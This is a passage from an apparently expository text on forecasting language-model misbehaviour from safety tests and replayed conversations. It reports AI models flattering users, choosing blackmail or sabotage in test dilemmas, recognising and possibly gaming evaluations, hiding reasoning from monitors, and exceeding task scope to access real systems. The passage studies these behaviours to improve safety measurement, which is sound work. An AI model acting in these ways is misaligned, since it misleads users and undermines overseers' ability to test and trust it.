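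Gorbett and colleagues say that ALine, the estimator by Baek and colleagues, fails when models share errors. That claim is too strong, because ALine allows for shared errors as long as agreement falls in step with accuracy. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, it nearly did on the shifts with strong fits. The leaderboard studies measured shared errors on one set of questions at a time, so they don't show whether models' errors overlap more when the data shift, which would make ALine overestimate accuracy.

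### A misleading line from collapsed models

A high R² can also come from models that have learned nothing useful. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict from census records whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The input was an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produced from a text version of each record. Many of the models collapsed, giving the same answer for everyone.

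In one experiment, 203 versions of a model were trained on data from California and tested in Puerto Rico. Of these, 125 predicted the lower income for everyone or almost everyone. Their accuracy was therefore the share of people with lower incomes, 62.0% in California and 89.4% in Puerto Rico. On a plot of in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy, all 125 sit at practically the same point. A fitted line passes close to that point, and R² is high because the point is counted 125 times. The other 78 models showed nothing like a linear relation.

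In Puerto Rico, the collapsed models appeared to be among the most accurate. Switching to the F1 score, which penalises a model for ignoring a class, made the results less misleading but did not remove the false correlation. Collapses occurred with all four language models that Mattioli and colleagues used for the embeddings.

Their study concerns the accuracy line, but collapsed models would distort an agreement line too. Two models that give everyone the same answer agree on every input in both states, whatever their accuracy. The probit of 100% is infinite, so these pairs can't be included in the fit. Pairs that have almost collapsed can be, and they would cluster at the top right of the plot. A developer can find such models without labels by counting how often each one predicts each class, and should exclude them before fitting the line.

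## Why safety test results differ from behaviour in use

Developers of language models want to forecast misbehaviour as well as wrong answers, for example how often a chatbot will lie about its work or help someone commit a crime. Both forecasts estimate a failure rate, the share of uses that go badly, but they rely on different evidence before release. A classifier's validation set is a random sample of ordinary cases with an answer key, whereas a safety test usually consists of prompts that people wrote or chose because they might provoke a bad reply. Free-form replies have no answer key, so developers often use another language model, called a grader, to classify which ones are failures.

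### Prompts chosen to provoke failure

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests use real prompts that drew bad replies from earlier models. The company reports the results when it releases a model and uses them in launch decisions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared these results with how often graders found the same failures in ChatGPT conversations after release. The table shows some figures for GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

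| Kind of bad reply | Share of test replies | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies | Test rate ÷ rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

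No single factor converts test results into rates in use. Dividing the test rate by 300 would give about the right rate for harassment, but a rate four times too high for graphic violence and five times too low for sexual content. The order of the categories also changes. Graphic violence was 2.5 times as common as sexual content in the test but only an eighth as common in use.

The difference in prompt mix between testing and use is a covariate shift, and the theory from classifier research applies to it unchanged. Suppose a model gives bad replies to 20% of hostile prompts and to no other prompts. If one prompt in 2,000 is hostile, the failure rate in use is 10 per 100,000 prompts. If one in 200 is hostile, the rate is 100 per 100,000. A test made only of hostile prompts gives a failure rate of 20% in both cases.

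Importance weighting could in principle correct for this, but the developer would need to know what share of real prompts each kind makes up. A developer can estimate that share for prompts taken from real conversations, but nobody knows it for an invented scenario, such as one in which an AI learns of an engineer's affair.

Choosing test prompts because an earlier model failed on them adds another distortion, which also affects ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because one particular network had misclassified them. A language model's replies are partly random, so some prompts enter the test because the older model happened to give a rare bad reply. That model would usually do better on those prompts if someone asked it again, so a new model can look safer than the old one without being safer.

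Such a test might still show whether a failure will become more or less common with the next model. Williams and colleagues checked this over three successive releases. The rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts results moved in the same direction in seven of them. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where the test result was 0.0% for all four models and so could not rank them, while the rate in use went from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. The test was right in seven of the other ten cases.

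### Too few models to fit a line

Researchers who study accuracy on the line can train hundreds of classifiers and test each one on labelled new data. A developer can plot a language model's failure rate in use only after the public has used the model. The developer can test any number of half-trained checkpoints, but can't plot their failure rates in use because they have no users.

Williams and colleagues nevertheless fitted a line for each kind of failure:

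log(rate in use) = α × log(test rate) + β.

They had three earlier models to fit it to, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Two unknowns and three points leave almost nothing with which to check the fit. For sexual content, the figures were:

| Model | Test rate | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4, predicted from the line | 6.7% | 53.9 |
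| GPT-5.4, measured | 6.7% | 110.2 |

The fitted slope is about −0.96, so the line predicts that a model with more failures in the test will have fewer in use. This is weak evidence of a real inverse relation, because three unrelated pairs of numbers would be in exactly opposite order by chance one time in six. The prediction was half the measured rate. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had no failures in the test, and the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000 in use, but the measured rate was 11.4. Other predictions were good, such as 12.1 for graphic violence, where the measured rate was 13.7.

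More models might not produce a straight line either. In the simple explanation by Recht and colleagues, a single quantity, skill, determines a classifier's accuracy on both the old and the new images. Different kinds of misbehaviour don't seem to depend on a single quantity. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of hateful replies in use rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, while help with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7. Accuracy on the line is therefore only an analogy for safety tests. It is a reason to look for a stable relation between test results and rates in use, but the evidence for classifiers gives no reason to expect one here.

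### Graders in place of an answer key

A grader's mistakes matter far more when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000. In a test where 20% of replies are bad, it flags 18.1% of replies, which is close to the true rate. In use, if ten replies in 100,000 are bad, it flags nine of them and about 100 good ones, so the measured rate is 11 times the true rate. The same arithmetic makes a sepsis alarm less reliable at a hospital with less sepsis, so this idea from classifier research also applies directly to safety tests.

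Williams and colleagues used versions of GPT-5 as graders, with separate instructions for each kind of failure. These graders must have had far fewer false alarms than this. The self-harm grader flagged 3.7 replies in 100,000, so its false alarms cannot exceed that rate. That rate doesn't limit how many failures the grader missed, however. The result for the same replies also depends on how strict the grader is, and OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's test results after changing its graders.

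Some kinds of misbehaviour are visible only in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Williams and colleagues count a claim as fabricated if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. GPT-5.4 did this 322 times per 100,000 replies. If a later model's reasoning left out these indications, the measured rate would drop even if its answers contained just as many false claims.

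Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may therefore have a lower failure rate partly because the grader can see less of its reasoning.

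### Failures that nobody measured

A safety test finds only the failures that someone wrote a measurement for, whereas a test with an answer key exposes every wrong answer, including mistakes nobody expected. OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

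According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of automated tests before release, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

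Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and launched the update. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and began restoring the old version the next day.

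The A/B test used real users and their own conversations, so unrepresentative prompts cannot explain this failure. The test measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings among its results. A model that had learned to win approval in training would therefore do well in the test too.

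OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process. A developer can always add a test for a failure that has already happened, but this gives no estimate of how many other kinds of failure remain unmeasured.

### Training that fits the test

Developers also use safety tests to decide what to fix, and a fix may improve behaviour only on the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over the three scenarios. It was pretrained before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so it could not have learned about them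 from that publication.

The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it resisted the temptation. They also tried quite different training data, where a user faces the dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.

| Additional training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
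| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows look equally good, but they differed on a separate automated audit covering a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result of those compared. The same gap appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

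Training on similar dilemmas made the test in-distribution, so a good result is evidence only about how the model will behave in more dilemmas of that kind. The dilemmas were out-of-distribution for the model trained on advice, so its good behaviour in them was better evidence about how it would behave in other new situations.

In another experiment, a different kind of indirect training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. It used stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model acts on its own with tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chats, even for tools the task never required, made behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster during training.

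Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Optimising for a safety test can also improve behaviour outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved results on public safety benchmarks for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once, which may have made narrow solutions less successful. Like Kutasov and colleagues, Chen and colleagues checked their repairs with further tests, so a failure that all the tests miss could survive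 in either study.

### Recognising the test

Language models can often detect that a conversation is a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, as Joe Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). A model that behaves better when it detects a test will do worse in use than its results suggest.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. They also had a monitor search the original model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was evaluating its alignment. A second monitor looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model is overseen, such as what a grader might want. The tests included programming tasks, a mathematics competition and scenarios designed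 to reveal scheming.

| Measure | Alignment tests | Capability tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% | None found | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.84% or more | 0.12% |

When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with the model, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in use.

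The first row shows how well a fresh copy of the model could recognise tests when it saw the complete transcript and was asked directly, whereas the original model was busy with a task. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions like those in a mathematics competition, or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

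The other rows better reflect what the model considered while it worked, but they cover only what it wrote down. At least 98.9% of the alignment transcripts were recognisable, and at most 26.8% explicitly mentioned an alignment evaluation. In transcripts without such a mention, the model may not have considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation, or may have done so without writing it down.

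None of the three measures shows that recognising a test changes behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests, mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, and would misbehave in 10% of conversations if it never suspected a test. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, it misbehaves in 0.1% of tests and 9.5% of real conversations. If suspicion makes no difference, it misbehaves in 10% of both, although its detection rates are the same.

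There is some evidence that a model's thoughts about being tested affect its decisions. Williams and colleagues had other models read the model's reasoning and judge how far these thoughts influenced it. They found influence more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations, but the reasoning may not give the real cause of a decision. A controlled experiment would remove the signs of a test while keeping the request the same, then compare the model's behaviour with and without them.

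An artificial setting can also make a model behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude read the blackmail dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the test overstates how often the model would behave this way in a real office.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed it was in a simulation might have taken less care than it would in ordinary work. The four cases alone can't show whether this happened, because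 they include no comparison with models that knew the systems were real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. The two explanations imply different forecasts of behaviour in use, because only better training would be expected to reduce misbehaviour when a model sees no sign of a test.

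Formally, evaluation awareness is another covariate shift, since test prompts contain signs of testing that real prompts lack. These signs also resemble a spurious feature, because good behaviour may depend on them and they will be missing in use. The theory behind accuracy on the line offers little help here, because the argument by Miller and colleagues requires a shift whose direction does not depend on the classifier. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, removing the signs of a test changes exactly what its good behaviour depended on.

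### The case for stress tests

A test can be a poor forecast of average behaviour and still be worth running. For a severe failure that can occur only in a particular situation,

failure rate in use = P(situation arises) × P(failure | situation).

A random sample of conversations reveals little about how often a very rare situation arises or how often the model fails in it. A stress test creates the situation on purpose, so it measures the failure rate directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends adversarial tests because its method of replaying past conversations could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

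Severe failures can be highly concentrated. After finding the four cases of unauthorised access, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other internal records, mostly for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. All four came from security tests built by one outside partner. Someone reading a random selection of the transcripts would almost certainly have missed them.

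Stress tests give stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. A failure proves that the model can behave that way, even if the prompt was unusual. A pass might mean that the model is safe, that it recognised the test, or that the tests did not include the situation in which it would fail. Kutasov and colleagues say that the 0% blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.5 describes its performance on their current tests and does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

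Even the second factor applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI saw failures in nine of 43 runs (21%), but Anthropic had switched off the security safeguards that it builds into its generally available models. To estimate the risk from a released model, a developer would need to know the failure rate with those safeguards on and how often users give the model this kind of task with access to the open internet.

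## Estimating rare failures from small samples

If a developer sees no failures in a safety test, they can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below a certain limit, not that it is zero. The limit depends on how many replies they tested.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use, and a developer tests *n* independent uses that represent real traffic. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean test is the one at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

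(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a result known as the rule of three.

With 10,000 clean replies, the bound is 0.03%. A model that failed at this rate would fail 3,000 times in ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million uses would take 30 million clean replies. The bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound for 10,000 clean replies doubles to 0.06%.

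Even a very large sample can miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a random sample of one million is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%. Williams and colleagues cite this case as a limitation of their method, which replays past conversations to obtain representative prompts.

### Elicitation probabilities

Counting failures treats all clean replies alike, although some queries are much more likely to cause a failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this likelihood with the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed query, sampled once, produces a given behaviour. For example, a query that gets 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it is far riskier than one with an elicitation probability of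 one in a billion.

A developer can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many replies to the query and counting the bad ones. For one exact wording of a harmful answer, the developer can instead calculate the probability from the model's output probabilities. This takes much less compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. The table compares this with a test that generates one reply per request by choosing the most probable token at each step.

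| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the target model. These harmless changes could shift the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

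### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

If a developer tests 1,000 queries and users send 100,000, the riskiest query after release will probably be riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier. They define *Q*(*n*) as the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives direct estimates up to about *Q*(1,000), and the rest comes from extrapolation:

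1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. Riskier queries have higher scores, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate *S*, the share of test queries with a score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares: log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
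5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability: *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

This example uses two points instead of ten. In the test, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability | −log *p* | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 13.8 | −2.63 |
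| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each row adds about 0.41 to the score, which is the same as multiplying −log *p* by two thirds.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, log *S* is approximately linear in the score when scores are high. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss changes steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Trying more queries is a little like training for longer, since both search for a better result. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove that the scores follow one.

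Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* deployment queries. The forecast is *Q*(*n*), or 1.7% for 100,000 queries in the illustration.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1.7%, it is one in 100,000.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

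Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, can be high even if every query has a low elicitation probability. It is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000. The deployment failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all queries, so a worst-query risk of 1.7% doesn't mean that 1.7% of replies will be bad.

### How accurate the forecasts were

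Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Another model wrote queries meant to draw out 19 kinds of dangerous information, and they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer for each kind. They compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of a line to the ten highest.

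The method used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that an underestimate can miss a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or wastes auditing effort.

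The next table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. For behaviour frequency, the researchers used the probability of one revealing keyword, given the preceding words of the harmful answer.

| Forecast | Test queries | Deployment queries | Error, straight line | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
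| Behaviour frequency | 100–1,000 | – | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If 72% of the forecasts were that close, the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny because they concern one exact sentence, and the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. The method is therefore better at showing whether a risk is negligible or substantial than at giving a precise figure.

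In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each reply contained key information. Forecasts of whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

The method also worked for behaviour that users had not tried to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different standing instructions, each describing a job and a personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. The error rose to 14 points on the questions that matter most to a developer, where no instruction in the test had raised the probability above 50%. A model's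 answers to such questions may differ from what it does in a real task.

### When deployment queries differ from test queries

All these experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. The forecast accounts for a change in the number of queries but not in the type. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage will often resemble future usage, but they acknowledge that people may find new uses for a more capable model and that attackers may adapt to it.

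An adaptive attacker also breaks the assumption that queries arrive independently. In the illustration, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1.7%. An attacker who finds this query and sends it 100 times has about an 82% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. If the attacker publishes the query, thousands of people may send it, making it much more common in deployment than the one in 100,000 it was in the test.

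Very small shifts can also make a worst-query forecast badly wrong. Suppose two in every million deployment queries are of a new and very dangerous kind. The total variation distance between test and deployment queries could be just two in a million, so the classical distance bound would guarantee almost the same average failure rate. But a deployment of a million queries would have an 86% chance of including at least one of these dangerous queries, which would determine the worst-query risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves more generally that two distributions can be extremely close by two other common measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their worst-query scores if the deployment is large enough.

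The forecast can fail even without distribution shift if the test set lacks a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a model instructed never to reveal a password. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, but 0.32% were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, so a line fitted to its results could not account for them. A deployment set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

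They also tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecast of the worst case was too low. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest value among 2,050 others. Jones and colleagues had found more overestimates than underestimates, but given these results, a developer can't assume that the method errs on the safe side.

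Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until its highest risk scores lie closer to a line. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game and, with gentler training, about threefold on the WildChat prompts. They warn that, like other training against a test, this may lower the score without making the model safer.

### Repeated tests of the same prompts

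*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses repeated sampling to compare models. The test set has 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy violations. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) takes up to 100 replies to each prompt, whereas an ordinary benchmark might take three. The main results use a temperature of zero, which makes replies as predictable as possible, but some prompts still got both good and bad replies.

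With three replies per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 replies per prompt, their failure rates differed widely, and the size of the difference depended on the definition of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
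| Harmful content, no clear refusal or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater concludes that shallow tests hide differences in reliability, but taking more replies makes an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because the benchmark gives half credit to a reply that neither refuses clearly nor contains harmful content. With the same half credit, Gemma's 100 replies per prompt would score about 0.88, still well below 0.978. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so something else about the two tests probably differed too. Repetition is more clearly useful for identifying prompts that fail only occasionally.

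### From a test rate to a number of incidents

Broadwater converts the failure rates into expected incidents with a simple formula:

expected failures = number of queries × failure rate.

With the broadest definition of failure, this gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS-20B. These numbers would be right only if real users sent the same mix of prompts as the test, which took an equal number from each risk category. Broadwater therefore describes the estimates as applying only to the conditions tested.

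Sampling more replies to the same 90 prompts can't solve this problem, because it gives a more precise failure rate for those prompts but doesn't show how common they are in use. The formula works when the prompts are representative, because each kind of prompt then counts in proportion to its share of traffic. Correlated failures would make the actual number of incidents less predictable but wouldn't change the expected number.

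### Stratified sampling with reweighting

Representative samples contain few failures, and samples of risky prompts give misleading rates. Stratified sampling combines the advantages of both. The developer divides real prompts into groups, called strata, samples the risky groups more heavily, and then weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic:

failure rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ,

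where *w*ⱼ is the share of real prompts in group *j* and *r*ⱼ is the failure rate measured there.

Suppose an automatic filter marks one real prompt in 1,000 as risky. The model fails on 1% of the risky prompts and on one in a million of the others, so its overall failure rate is about 11 per million. A random sample of 20,000 prompts would contain about 20 risky ones and would have an 80% chance of showing no failures. If the developer instead tests 10,000 prompts from each group, the risky group should produce about 100 failures. Dividing those 100 failures by all 20,000 prompts would give a failure rate of 5,000 per million, which is far too high. Weighting the risky group's 1% by its 0.1% share of real prompts gives its correct contribution to the overall rate, 10 per million, with a margin of about two either way.

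The ordinary prompts are now the main source of uncertainty. The developer will probably see no failures among the 10,000 tested, but by the rule of three, the failure rate on ordinary prompts could still be as high as 300 per million. Stratified sampling therefore measures the risk in the groups where the developer expects failures, but it can't rule out many more failures elsewhere.

Neyman allocation, the standard rule for dividing a sample, accounts for this by making each group's sample proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Here it would assign about 91% of the tests to the ordinary prompts, because there are so many of them. *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out that in practice nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, so the developer has to estimate them from the same samples and adjust the allocation during testing.

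Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also sample likely errors more often within each group, then correct for this with importance weighting. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, the method's mean squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of random sampling's. The improvement was much smaller on some other datasets, and weighting without groups sometimes did better. The lowest error rate they tested was 0.44%, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for failures that occur once in a million uses.

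Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to replies instead of prompts. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under that version as under the original, the estimated elicitation probability is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

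Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need an unsafe version. They use the model's internal activity to estimate which unfinished replies are most likely to end in failure, and periodically shift effort to those.

Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling to estimate very rare failures from past conversations. They add that it would still miss failures that arise from a new model's abilities if no past conversation calls on those abilities. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately producing failures can also be dangerous in itself, so they prefer extrapolation.

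## Replaying past conversations to forecast misbehaviour rates

A developer whose chatbot is already in use has a large supply of representative prompts in its past conversations. The developer can have a new model answer the same messages and use its share of bad replies to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed this into a method called deployment simulation. They applied it to three successive releases of ChatGPT's models and compared the forecasts with the rates they measured in use.

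### The five steps

Let X be the candidate model and Y the model that people are using now.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
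4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for replies by model X to conversation prefixes from model Y, so 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers messages that users sent to GPT-5.2. For a kind of misbehaviour *c*, *r*_c(X → Y) is the rate in the simulation and *r*_c(X) is the rate once people use X. The method uses *r*_c(X → Y) as an estimate of *r*_c(X). If 50 out of 200,000 replies in the 5.4 → 5.2 simulation contain harassment, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is 25 per 100,000.

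Because the prefixes are representative, the simulated rates need no conversion. But the method assumes people will ask X roughly what they asked Y. The prefixes also contain Y's earlier replies, so X often has to continue a conversation that began with Y.

### The data and the timing of the forecasts

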